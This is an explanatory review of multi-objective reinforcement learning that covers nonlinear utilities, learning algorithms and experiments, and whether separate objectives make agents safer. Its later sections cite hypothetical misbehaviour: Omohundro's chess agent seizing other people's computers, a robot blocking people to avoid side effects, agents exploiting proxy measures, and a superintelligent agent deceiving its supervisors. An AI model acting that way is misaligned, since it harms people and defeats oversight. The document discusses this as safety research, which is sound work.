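Even if a nonlinear utility has a scalar form, an agent may not be able to learn to maximise it. Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which ignores rewards already received. Let u be the utility function, C the reward vector the agent has already collected, and G the one it has yet to collect. If u is a weighted sum, C adds the same amount to the utility of every option. If u is nonlinear, u(C + G) generally differs from u(C) + u(G), and C can change which action is best, so the Bellman equation fails.

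The following example adapts one by Kim and colleagues. The last step of a run offers three actions, and the utility is the product of the two totals:

| Already collected | Action 1 adds (9, 1) | Action 2 adds (4, 4) | Action 3 adds (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 | **16** | 9 |
| (2, 0) | 11 | 24 | **27** |

An agent that has received no reward so far should take action 2, while an agent that has already received (2, 0) should take action 3. If both are in the same state, no single set of values for that state can select the right action for both.

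The same thing can happen with one objective. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) describes investment bankers before the 2008 crash. Their salaries were safe however much they lost, but their bonuses depended on their profits. After a loss, they could still earn a bonus only by following an increasingly risky strategy.

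Adding C to the state solves the problem under ESR but not under SER, because under SER the value of an action also depends on what the agent does on other runs.

### A test with nine policies

In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) measured how much this harms Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. For each action in each state, Q-learning keeps a Q-value, which estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. The multi-objective version stores a vector for each action and uses u to choose between the actions.

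Their test environment, Space Traders, has only two decisions. A trader carries a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment, choosing one of three routes for each leg. A failure on either leg ends the run.

| Route | Chance of success | Average time, A to B | Average time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

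The trader wants the fastest policy that completes at least 88 per cent of trips. Three of the nine deterministic policies are reliable enough. Taking the indirect route both ways always succeeds but takes 22 units of time. Going out indirectly and returning directly succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 19.9. Going out directly and returning indirectly also succeeds 90 per cent of the time but takes only 14.5, so it is the best of the nine.

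Q-learning usually misses the best policy. At planet B, the direct route home has a 90 per cent chance of success, above the 88 per cent limit, and is faster than the indirect route, so the agent learns to return directly. Then only the indirect route out keeps the overall success rate above the limit, and the agent ends up with the policy that takes 19.9 time units. Its choice at planet B doesn't take into account that a direct flight out would already have used up most of the acceptable risk. Including the accrued reward in the state, as the algorithm did, doesn't help, because every trader who reaches planet B has accrued zero for success, whichever route they took.

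Ding and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times, for 20,000 trips each, and counted how often it ended with the best deterministic policy. This score matches the utility the agent was trying to maximise. They also repeated the training with a learning rate that fell gradually to zero. The learning rate determines how far each new trip shifts the estimates.

| Method | Correct, constant learning rate | Correct, falling learning rate |
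|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-objective Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty of 1 for a failed trip | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Added statistics about other trips | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choosing a whole policy in advance | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The first three methods can fail even with perfect estimates. With a falling learning rate, the standard algorithm learned the same wrong policy in all 20 runs. The penalty helps because a trader who flew out directly now arrives with an expected accrued reward of −0.1, a signal that the trader has used up some of the acceptable risk. But when Ding and colleagues added one intermediate state to the direct route, this signal disappeared and the method failed in all 20 runs.

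The third method records how often the agent visits each state and what it earns on trips that don't pass through that state. When the experimenters swapped the travel times of the two legs, the method failed all 20 times with either learning rate. The statistics included exploratory trips, which made planet B seem harder to reach than it was under the agent's current policy.

Choosing a whole policy in advance avoids the problem, since the agent makes no separate decision at planet B. However, the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With three actions, two states give nine policies and 20 states give about 3.5 billion.

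### Noise and interference

With a constant learning rate, the errors come instead from noisy estimates. An agent with an ordinary scalar reward that slightly misjudges two actions will at worst choose one that is nearly as good. With a threshold, a small error can make an unacceptable policy look acceptable. Ding and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, so each estimate behaves roughly like an average over the last 200 trips. For a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, such an average has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, which is as large as the policy's margin above the 88 per cent threshold. In one run, the direct route both ways, which succeeds only 81 per cent of the time, twice looked like the best policy after a series of lucky trips.

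In 2024, Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley described a related problem they call value function interference. It arises when very different vectors have similar utilities and the agent averages them into one estimate. Suppose the utility is the smaller of two totals. An agent can take a guaranteed (2, 2), or move to a state where it chooses between (6, 1) and (1, 6). Both of those options have a utility of 1, so the agent breaks the tie at random, and its estimate for moving on becomes the average, (3.5, 3.5). That estimate has a utility of 3.5, so the agent moves on and gets a utility of 1 on every run instead of 2.

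Under SER, the random choice would produce that average over many runs, but under ESR, using the average to value the choice is a mistake, which can occur even when the environment has no randomness. Always breaking the tie the same way fixes this example, because the estimate then settles at (6, 1) or (1, 6). Vamplew and his co-authors found that consistent tie-breaking reduces interference but does not always remove it. Under ESR, the agent can instead learn the expected utility rather than the expected vector, so that moving on gets its correct value of 1.

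### Methods for ESR

Several algorithms for ESR do this. Nianli Peng, Muhang Tian and Brandon Fain published one in 2025 for planning with a known environment. It extends the Bellman equation to the totals so far, C, and the current step, t:

V(s, C, t) = the highest value, over actions, of E[V(s′, C + r, t + 1)]

At the end of the run, V is u(C), and the algorithm works backwards from these final values. If the rewards can take any value, there are infinitely many possible totals, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid.

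The result is provably close to optimal if u is smooth. The running time is pseudopolynomial for a fixed number of objectives, so it grows with the size of the rewards, not just with the number of digits needed to write them.

The number of objectives has to be small because the number of possible combinations of reward totals grows exponentially with it. Suppose a run has 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the final totals must be correct to within 1. Rounding errors can add up over the 100 steps, so the grid needs a spacing of 0.01, which gives about 10,000 possible totals for each objective. Two objectives give 100 million combinations for every state and step, and four give 10 million billion, though many of these may be impossible to reach.

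Expected utility policy gradient, by Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, avoids the grid by learning from sampled runs. A neural network takes the state, the totals so far and the step, and outputs a probability for each action. After a run, the algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

−Σ u(Cₜ + Fₜ) × log π(aₜ | sₜ, Cₜ, t)

where Fₜ is the reward vector collected from step t onwards and π is the probability that the network gave to the action taken. Runs with high utility therefore make their actions more likely in future. A gatherer who brings home (4, 4) reinforces that day's choices with a weight of 4, while a day that brings (8, 0) has a weight of zero.

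The method needs no Bellman equation because it applies u only to complete returns. But Cₜ + Fₜ is the same total at every step of a run, so every action in a good run gets the same credit, including the bad ones. The algorithm therefore needs many runs to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Hayes and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which plans from the agent's current situation by simulating possible futures. The search repeats four steps:

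1. Follow the tree of actions explored so far until it reaches a situation with an untried action.
2. Add that action to the tree.
3. Choose random actions until the simulated run ends.
4. Apply u to everything collected, including what the agent had before the search began, and use the result to update every action on the path.

An ordinary search for expected returns would average the returns in the fourth step. To decide which branch to follow in the first step, the search adds a bonus to each action's average utility:

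average utility + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the action, N is the number of times it has reached that decision, and c controls the size of the bonus. Rarely tried actions get a larger bonus.

A second version keeps several estimates for each action. After each simulated run, it tosses a coin for each estimate and updates the estimate only if the coin lands heads, so the estimates for rarely tried actions tend to differ more. The search then picks one estimate per action at random and takes the action with the highest. Hayes and colleagues report that both versions outperform earlier methods on the expected utility of the returns, which they were designed to maximise. Both require a known utility function and a way to simulate the environment.

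### Following the gradient under SER

Ding and colleagues suggest policy gradients as the most promising direction for SER too, since these methods adjust a whole policy at once. Let J be the vector of a policy's average returns. By the chain rule, the direction that raises u(J) fastest is

∇u(J) = Σ (∂u/∂Jᵢ) × ∇Jᵢ

where ∇Jᵢ is the change to the policy that raises the average on objective i fastest. At any moment, this is the gradient for a weighted sum, with ∂u/∂Jᵢ as the weight on objective i. As the averages change, so do the weights.

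If the utility is log x + log y, the weights are 1/x and 1/y. A gatherer who averages eight baskets of fish and two bundles of wood has weights of 0.125 and 0.5, so an extra bundle is worth four extra baskets. The agent shifts some time to the woods, recalculates the weights and repeats. It has to move gradually, because the best policy for the current weights is to spend every day in the woods, which would leave it with no fish.

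Small steps are guaranteed to lead to the best policy only if u is concave, meaning that the utility of any mixture of two return vectors is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Otherwise the agent can get stuck at a worse policy. Suppose the gatherer can get (10, 0) from the river, (0, 12) from the woods, or any mixture of the two, and the utility is x² + y². The woods give the highest utility, 144. But if the gatherer starts from an average of (8, 2.4), the weights are 16 on fish and 4.8 on wood. The river then scores 160 and the woods about 58, so the gatherer moves towards the river and stays there, with a utility of 100.

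The agent also has to calculate the weights from estimated averages, which biases them. Suppose the true average of fish is 5, so the correct weight is 0.2. If half of the estimates are 4 and half are 6, they are right on average, but the resulting weights of 0.25 and about 0.167 average about 0.208. If the estimates are 4.5 and 5.5, the average weight is about 0.202. More data reduces the bias, but collecting a large batch of runs before every update slows training.

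Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is why earlier policy-gradient methods needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to get within ε of the best utility, while ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number proportional to 1/ε². Reducing the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many samples at the first rate and 100 times as many at the second. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that an agent with a concave utility can also achieve the 1/ε² rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

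Their method usually collects a small batch of runs and occasionally a large one. It draws a whole number q with probability 1/2^q, collects 2^q runs, and calculates the weights from all the runs and again from the first half. It multiplies the difference by 2^q and adds it to the weights calculated from a single run. If q exceeds a set limit, it uses only the weights from the single run.

The factor 2^q cancels the probability 1/2^q, so the average correction is the sum of the differences between the estimates from successive batch sizes. The intermediate terms in that sum cancel, leaving only the bias of the largest permitted batch. With a limit of 1,024 runs, the method collects only about ten runs per update on average, but the updates vary more from one to the next. They show that the extra procedure is unnecessary if u is smooth enough, because the bias of an ordinary batch then falls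 fast enough by itself.

The theorem has conditions that exclude some of the utilities in this debate. The weights have to change smoothly with the averages, but if u is the smaller of two averages, all the weight jumps from wood to fish as soon as wood overtakes fish, so a designer would have to use a smooth approximation. With logarithms, every average has to stay above some positive level. The proof also assumes that every parameter of the policy keeps a measurable influence on its actions, which fails for common types of policy as they become almost deterministic.

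### Guarantees for large environments

The number of samples is a useful guide only if the agent finds the important states. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study exploration in environments with too many states to learn about individually. They assume that a short list of known features describes each state and action, and that the transition probabilities are linear in these features. Their agent estimates how often it visits each state-action pair, uses the gradient of the utility as a temporary reward, and adds a bonus for parts of the environment it knows little about.

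An agent that collects new runs for every update needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε⁴. Reusing old runs reduces this to 1/ε², but with an additional error that depends on the type of policy. Both rates match those for standard reinforcement learning under similar assumptions.

But this result doesn't directly cover most of the users in this debate. Lin and colleagues define the utility as a sum of concave functions, one for each step, and each function depends on how often the agent visits each state-action pair at that step. This suits an agent that imitates an expert or explores evenly. But the logarithm of a gatherer's average daily harvest depends on the morning and afternoon together, and can't be split into one function for each. Lin and colleagues also assume that the gradient for each state-action pair depends only on the visits to that pair or, in an extension, to a limited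 number of pairs, while the total harvest may depend on all of them.

### Learning from recorded data

Often an agent can't experiment and must learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. For this setting, Kim and colleagues developed AETDICE, which handles their combined utility g(E[f(G)]). First, it includes the reward accrued so far in every recorded state and replaces each reward with the resulting change in f. Second, it estimates how much more or less often each recorded situation would occur under the best policy than it does in the data. Third, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that the best policy would take more often. A penalty keeps the policy close to the data.

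In a simulated taxi service for two groups of passengers, the method learned the behaviour the theory predicts. Under ESR, the taxi served both groups in every episode, while under SER it served only one randomly chosen group per episode. After three deliveries to the first group, the ESR taxi switched to the second, while the SER taxi in the same state continued with the first.

One test used a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, movement in each of two perpendicular directions. An exponential utility rewards going far in one direction within each run, while a logarithm rewards a balance between the two directions across runs. The best behaviour is therefore to go straight in one direction on each run and vary the direction between runs. AETDICE scored 13.69, compared with 13.05 for the best of three weighted sums and 13.04 for a method designed for SER. Because the score is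 a sum of two logarithms, the gap of 0.64 between AETDICE and the best weighted sum means that the product of the two expected utilities was about 1.9 times as high with AETDICE.

This is good evidence because the score is the utility the agent was trained to maximise. But when Kim and colleagues replaced the logarithm with an equal-weight sum of the two exponential utilities, a weighted-sum agent that put all its weight on the second direction did well. It scored 1,222, compared with 689 for one that weighted both directions equally. If a nonlinear utility rewards extremes, a weighted sum with the right weights may be enough to find a good policy.

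In another test, a walking robot trained to maximise distance per unit of effort saved energy by crouching and fell in 21.3 per cent of episodes. Adding a utility for staying upright reduced the rate of falls to 1.7 per cent.

The data also has to cover suitable combinations of state and accrued reward, and each additional objective increases the number of combinations. If no recorded taxi switched groups after three deliveries, AETDICE can't learn to make that switch.

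### The negative results

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report the opposite experience with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update (20 per cent in their experiments). They tried several kinds of nonlinear scalarisation, and each either made training unstable or lost its intended advantage.

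One variant replaced the weighted sum of the objectives' training losses with a smooth version of the maximum. It behaved like a weighted sum when the effect was weak, and training became unstable when it was strong. Another variant weighted each objective in inverse proportion to how far its estimated value was above a worst-case level. When that margin is small, a small error in the estimate can double the weight. They explain that PPO's limit assumes updates are proportional to an action's estimated advantage, and that a nonlinear transformation breaks this proportionality.

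This is a useful warning to engineers, but only weak evidence against nonlinear utilities. The appendix that describes these attempts reports no scores. In the main experiments, "expected utility" means a weighted sum of average returns, averaged over random weights, so it doesn't measure how well an agent serves a user with a nonlinear utility.

The variants also differ from the methods for ESR and SER. The smooth maximum combines training losses rather than returns, so it is not a utility of returns. The inverse weights come closer to the gradient of a logarithmic utility, but they depend on the estimated value of the current state, while SER requires weights based on the policy's overall averages. Ambadkar and colleagues tried a global estimate, which made the weights stable, but rejected it because the weights no longer adapted to the situation. Under SER, however, all states should share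 the same weights at any given point in training.

The reward-free study by Chen and colleagues has a similar problem. A smooth form of Chebyshev scalarisation scored lower than the weighted sum, but the study measured utility with a weighted sum. Suppose the gatherer can mix whole days at the river and in the woods, and puts a weight of 0.6 on fish. Maximising the weighted sum gives (10, 0), which scores 6. Chebyshev scalarisation gives (6, 4), which scores 5.2 by the same measure. But Chebyshev scalarisation is meant to keep the largest weighted shortfall small, and that shortfall is 2.4 for (6, 4) and 4 for (10, 0).

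The study's other main measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region that the discovered policies dominate. It measures how good and varied the whole set of policies is, but not whether each user gets the right one.

### Which cases are tractable

Under SER, the answer depends largely on whether the agent may randomise. Space Traders is hard for Q-learning partly because the experiment allows only deterministic policies. A trader could teleport out and return indirectly on four trips out of five, and take the indirect route both ways on the fifth. This mixed policy succeeds on exactly 88 per cent of trips and takes 11.2 units of time on average, compared with 14.5 for the best deterministic policy.

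Computers can find the best such mixture efficiently by solving a linear program, because the success rate and the average time are both linear in the occupancy measure. Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that this kind of problem is NP-hard in general if the policy has to be deterministic, so no known efficient method always works. A company with many ships has little reason to insist on a deterministic policy.

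Concave utilities of average returns are tractable when randomising is acceptable, and the number of samples needed now grows at the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Convex utilities, which reward extremes, are manageable with few objectives. Their best value always occurs at a corner of the set of achievable averages, so an agent can solve the weighted-sum problem for many different weights and keep the best result. Utilities that are neither concave nor convex have no comparable guarantee, and searching the whole set quickly gets harder as the number of objectives grows.

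Under ESR, the difficulty of learning depends less on the shape of u than on the number of totals the agent has to track. With two or three objectives and short runs, the agent can plan almost exactly. With many objectives or long runs, it has to rely on neural networks and sampled runs, and may settle on a poor policy without anyone noticing, as the ESR program in the toxic-exposure study seems to have done. The robot experiments by Kim and colleagues show that this approach can work with two or three objectives. There is no practical guarantee or comparable experiment for an agent with a separate objective for each of Schwartz's ten human values.

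## Whether several objectives make an agent safer

For Vamplew and colleagues, safety is the main reason to accept the extra cost of learning with several objectives. They argued in 2018, and again in the 2022 critique, that an agent should have separate objectives for matters such as safety and ethics alongside its main task. The argument combines four claims:

- Maximising one quantity without limit is dangerous.
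- Separate objectives are easier to specify correctly than a single number.
- An agent with separate objectives can notice an unfamiliar trade-off and leave the decision to a person.
- Such an agent can explain its choices objective by objective.

The 2022 article supports these claims with reasoning and examples rather than experiments, though other studies have tested parts of the argument. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, but most of it is about the shape of the utility function, not the number of rewards.

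### How much of one objective an agent will sacrifice

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, repeat Stephen Omohundro's example of an agent whose only goal is to win at chess. The agent might take over other people's computers to play slightly better, because nothing else counts in its reward. A second objective with a fixed weight would lower the agent's reward for causing this harm, but a large enough gain could still outweigh any amount of harm.

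Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested this in a small foraging problem that Matthias Rolf had designed. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 to food and subtracts 0.09 from drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 to drink and subtracts 0.018 from food. An empty tile lies between the two tiles.

After 1,000 steps on the food tile, the agent has gained 100 of food and lost 90 of drink, for a sum of 10. If it spends five steps drinking for every step eating, ignoring walking time, it gains about 1.7 of each, for a sum of 3.3. An agent that maximises the sum therefore stays on the food tile and lets its drink run down. Changing the weights doesn't produce a balance either. The food tile is best if drink counts less than about 1.07 times as much as food, and the drink tile is best if it counts more.

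In the experiment, the agent with a weighted sum did settle on one resource. Smith and colleagues compared it with an agent that applies a curve to each objective and then adds the results:

u(x) = ln(1 + x) for gains, and u(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for losses

They call this approach soft maximin because the worst objective has the most influence, but the others still affect the choice. Over the last 5,000 steps of each trial, this agent spent 57 per cent of its time on the drink tile and 11 per cent on the food tile, close to the five-to-one ratio that maintains both supplies.

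Rolf's own formula is equivalent to using 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well. It is bounded above, so no gain is ever worth more than 1. The table shows how large a gain on one objective has to be to make up for a loss on another:

| Loss | Equal-weight sum | Soft maximin | Rolf's bounded utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | no gain is enough |
| 2 | 2 | 594 | no gain is enough |
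| 3 | 3 | 194 million | no gain is enough |

Under soft maximin, the gain needed to offset a loss rises steeply as the loss grows, but a large enough gain can still offset it. Under the bounded utility, no gain on any single other objective can compensate for a loss above 0.69. However, the agent also passes up large gains that would require little sacrifice. When Smith and colleagues added a tile with plenty of gold, the soft maximin agent visited it on about 258 of the last 5,000 steps and ended up with slightly less food and drink. Rolf's agent visited it on about 40 steps, and once the gold's value passed a certain point, the agent visited less often as the value rose further.

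Both curves depend on the units of measurement. If a designer records all gains and losses in units 100 times as large, a loss of 2 becomes 0.02. The gain that soft maximin requires to offset it, converted back to the old units, falls from 594 to 2.04. The curve is then almost straight over the relevant range, so it gives almost no protection. Smith and colleagues designed their formula for values between about −3 and 3.

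### Low-impact agents

A low-impact agent pursues its main task while disturbing its surroundings as little as possible. Dario Amodei and colleagues proposed the idea in 2016 as a safeguard against goals that leave out something important. For instance, a robot should avoid knocking things over whatever its task is.

The 2021 study by Vamplew and his colleagues was the first to treat low impact explicitly as a problem with several objectives. They based the second reward on changes in the state of the environment, so nobody has to list in advance what could go wrong. In one task, an agent can take a shortcut through some doors. The second reward is -1 when the agent changes the doors from their original state and +1 when it restores that state, so an agent that closes the doors behind it has no net penalty.

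Smith and colleagues reran four of these tasks, training each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeating each experiment 100 times. The agents received one reward for the task and another for low impact. The researchers scored them on a third measure that the agents never saw, which included a penalty for lasting damage. One agent, from the 2021 study, considers the task only after keeping impact within a set threshold. The last column shows a weighted sum that counts impact 100 times as heavily as the task.

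| Task | Weighted sum | Soft maximin | Threshold | Weighted sum, impact × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close doors after passing | 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Carry bottles that can break | 27.4 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Move a box without trapping it | −4 | 4.4 | 40 | 40 |
| Carry bottles that can't break | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

At the original scale, the weighted sum did clearly worse in three of the four tasks. In the task with doors, for example, an agent that leaves them open gets 45 for the task and −1 for impact, a sum of 44. Closing them takes two extra steps and gets 43. An agent maximizing the sum therefore leaves the doors open, and the hidden penalty reduces its score to 25. Under soft maximin, leaving them open is worth ln 46 − 1.72, or about 2.1, and closing them is worth ln 44, or about 3.8, so the agent closes them.

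But the weighted sum needs only a weight above 2 on impact to give the same behaviour. With a weight of 100, it matched the threshold agent in all four tasks. These tasks therefore show that a weighted sum with poorly chosen weights is unsafe, not that safe behaviour requires a nonlinear utility. The experimenters could tell which weights were good because they could see the hidden score.

Soft maximin has the advantage of being less sensitive to the size of the task reward. If that reward becomes 100 times as large, the difference between ln 4,501 and ln 4,301 is still only about 0.05, so the agent continues to close the doors, while the agent with the weighted sum leaves them open. But when Smith and colleagues shrank the impact reward to a hundredth of its original size, every agent left the doors open, including the threshold agent, because the experimenters had not readjusted its threshold.

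Soft maximin also did badly in the task with the box. Its average of 4.4 corresponds to finding the safe solution in 19 of 100 repetitions and leaving the box stuck in a corner in the other 81. The threshold agent solved this task but was slower to learn to carry breakable bottles. With two bottles in hand, it risked dropping one at every step. During training, this risk sometimes seemed unacceptable whatever it did, so it stopped making progress. The 2021 study also found the problem with noisy estimates that Ding and colleagues later examined in Space Traders.

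### What a bounded scalar reward can do

A designer can limit a scalar reward too. The agent that collects round pebbles could receive 1 for each of the first 100 pebbles and nothing after. Vamplew and colleagues themselves mention satisficing, or aiming for a good enough result, as an alternative to unlimited maximisation. A scalar reward could also express the forager's balance if the state included the running totals.

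Conversely, a vector reward doesn't protect anything if the agent combines its entries with fixed weights, because the limit on sacrifices comes from the shape of u. A nonlinear u can also make outcomes worse, as it did for the worker in the toxic-exposure study whose dose was already past the steep part of the curve. Smith and colleagues tried squaring the losses on safety, which makes large losses count for more but reduces a loss of 0.1 to 0.01, and an agent will exploit such a weakness as readily as a bad weight.

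A bounded reward also doesn't remove every reason for extreme behaviour. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of having 100 pebbles can still raise its expected reward by counting them again, guarding the beach or keeping people away. Its designers need to discourage such side effects, which they could do with a separate objective or a penalty inside the scalar reward.

### Objectives that the designer forgets or defines badly

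Vamplew and colleagues argue for separate objectives by pointing out that the engineers who build a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be responsible for its use. Separate rewards let them leave the trade-off to others. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on a complete list of objectives.

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a user who cares about several things that compete for limited resources but tells the agent about only some of them. The agent keeps increasing a utility function that rises with each one it was told about. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the agent eventually pushes the unmentioned things to their lowest possible levels, and they identified when this makes the user's overall utility arbitrarily low.

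Suppose an agent must divide 12 units of a dam's water among the turbines, the fields and the wildlife in the river, but its designer forgot to include the wildlife in its objectives. If the agent maximises the sum of the logarithms of the amounts for the turbines and the fields, it gives six units to each and none to the river. The nonlinear utility keeps the agent from neglecting the fields in favour of the turbines, but it doesn't protect the river. Adding more objectives helps only if one of them covers the river.

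If utility stopped rising at four units each, the agent would have no reason to take the last four units, but also no reason to leave them in the river. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two better remedies. The user can update the agent's objectives over time, or the reward can refer to the whole state of the environment, as it does for low-impact agents.

*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, also starts from incomplete objectives. It adds to the agent's reward a term for how well others in the environment can expect to do in future. This can protect something the designer forgot, as long as it matters to someone else whose return the agent can estimate. The extra term can be part of a scalar reward, so this protection doesn't require a vector reward.

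General penalties for side effects can give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, even one caused by other agents, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). A household robot with such a penalty might stop people from eating their lunch. They traced some of these incentives to the baseline state with which the agent compares the world, and others to how it measures the difference. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) still listed important difficulties with such penalties as unsolved.

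An objective on the list can also be a poor measure of what the designer wants. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of household agents that trade locally generated electricity. Bluff bids may earn the household more money, so Vamplew and colleagues would like such agents to have more than one objective. But an objective that discourages bluffing needs a definition of bluffing, and an agent may find a form of manipulation that the definition misses.

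Smith and colleagues suggest that several measures may be harder to exploit than one if they are only loosely related and none can dominate, though they did not test this. Suppose an honest policy scores 5 on each of two measures, and another policy exploits the first measure to score 20 but scores only 1 on the second. The exploiting policy has the higher sum, 21 to 10, but the honest policy has the higher product, 25 to 20. This protection is limited, because the exploiting policy would also have the higher product if it scored 2 on the second measure. If it can exploit both measures, no way of combining them will help.

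### Training language models on several rewards

Language models offer a practical test, because their developers want them to be both helpful and harmless. Anthropic's first paper on the subject, in 2022, combined these two qualities with linear weights, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, point out. Researchers have since tried nonlinear combinations. In 2024, Zihao Wang, Victor Veitch and their co-authors measured each reward relative to a reference answer, as r, and transformed it before adding:

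u(r) = −ln(1 + e^(−r))

This utility can't rise above zero, so being extremely helpful can't make up for being harmful. Under a plain sum, an answer with 6 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness beats one with 1 for each, by 4 to 2. After the transformation, the first scores −2.13 and the second −0.63, so the second is better. Wang and colleagues reported substantial improvements over adding the untransformed rewards.

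Ted Moskovitz and colleagues studied a related problem in 2023. Beyond a certain point, raising a language model's score on a reward model no longer improves its answers, and with several reward models this point depends on how strongly their scores are correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to keep the language model from raising any score past that point.

Both results support placing limits on each objective. They are weaker evidence for vector rewards, because Wang and his co-authors convert the separate scores into one number before the model learns from it. This conversion loses little when the model gives a single answer, since that answer is the whole run.

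### Language models with two needs to balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can balance objectives over many steps. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, and gave each model ten trials of 100 steps per task. After every step, the model saw the current amounts and its rewards. In one task, it had to keep two quantities near a target while both changed at random, and having too much or too little of either reduced the reward. In another, it divided a limited harvest between two goods, with each good adding less value the more of it the model had.

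Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to keep near a target. When they had two, they often began well and then lost control of one. In one trial, GPT-4o mini started adding 15 units of the second quantity, then 20, then 25, although that quantity was already about 300 units above its target. Near the end, the model was adding 325 units at a time and the second quantity was nearly 11,000 units above its target, while the first was still within a few units of its target.

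In one trial of the harvest task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even choices but put everything into the first good from step 11 onwards, finishing with 1,076 of that good and 154 of the other. A hint to balance the goods helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still finished one trial with the hint at 125 of one good and 1,105 of the other.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same tests, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that the models usually did not recover after such a change. Some trials went well to the end. The paper prints selected failures without total scores, so it is hard to judge how common each kind is.

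Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers combine rewards linearly in training and so leave models with a tendency to pursue one objective. The results don't fit this explanation very well. In the harvest task, every division of the limited harvest gives the same total, 1,230, so an equal-weight sum gives no reason to prefer an extreme division to an even one. In the task with targets, linear rewards might explain why a model neglects one objective, but not why it overshoots the other by thousands, because overshooting reduces the reward for that quantity and a sum of the two rewards with any positive weights would still penalise it.

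They also hypothesize that the models begin to imitate their own recent actions. This fits the steady increases of five units better, although none of the hypotheses has been tested. The experiments show that telling a language model about two bounded objectives, and showing it suitable rewards, may not be enough for it to pursue both reliably. They don't show how an agent trained on those rewards would behave. Both models are also now well behind the best ones.

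### Deferring to people and explaining decisions

Vamplew and colleagues illustrate the claim about deferring with the example of a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. If it can detect that the right trade-off is unclear, it can ask someone or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either, so the system has to act at once and report its decision for review.

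To do this, the system needs some measure of its uncertainty about the trade-off. Suppose stopping the line has a penalty of 10, carrying on does 1 unit of harm to the bird, and the designers have said only that a unit of harm to an animal has a weight between 1 and 20. The system should carry on if the weight is below 10 and stop if it is above 10, so it has a reason to ask. If the designers had fixed the weight at 1 in a scalar reward, the system would carry on without asking.

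A vector reward makes this calculation easy, but a scalar agent could do something similar if it were uncertain about its reward function. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a system without an explicit list of objectives could learn human preferences with some uncertainty and ask for clarification. In a forum post, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert expect such systems to develop several objectives on their own as they learn what people want. The factory system also needs an objective for animal safety, which many factory designers would not think to include.

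Smith and colleagues propose a simpler rule for when the agent should ask a person. The agent would also work out what it would do under a plain sum of the objectives, and would ask when the nonlinear utility rules out that action and leaves no other usable plan. This would suit the agent stuck holding two bottles. They haven't tested the rule, so it isn't known how often the agent would interrupt people, or whether it would ask in the cases that matter.

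Separate estimates help most directly with explanations. Vamplew and colleagues say that a single-objective agent can report only the state it perceived and that its action maximised its reward. An agent with separate estimates for the task and for impact could explain that closing the doors took two extra steps and avoided an impact of 1. It could add that it would have left them open if a unit of impact were worth less than two steps. A supervisor could then see whether the agent misjudged the consequences or had the wrong trade-off.

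A scalar agent's developers can get much of this by recording the components separately, even if the agent learns only from their sum. The separate records make the explanation possible, whatever the shape of u. With multi-policy learning, the supervisor can also respond by choosing another policy. Vamplew and colleagues propose that people regularly review what the agent did, then change the trade-off or add an objective. This is a practical way to update an incomplete list of objectives if people notice the damage while they can still correct it.

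The cycle also depends on honest explanations that people can understand. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its supervisors or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They expect an agent with several objectives to be more transparent than one with a single objective, but don't claim that this would guarantee control over it.
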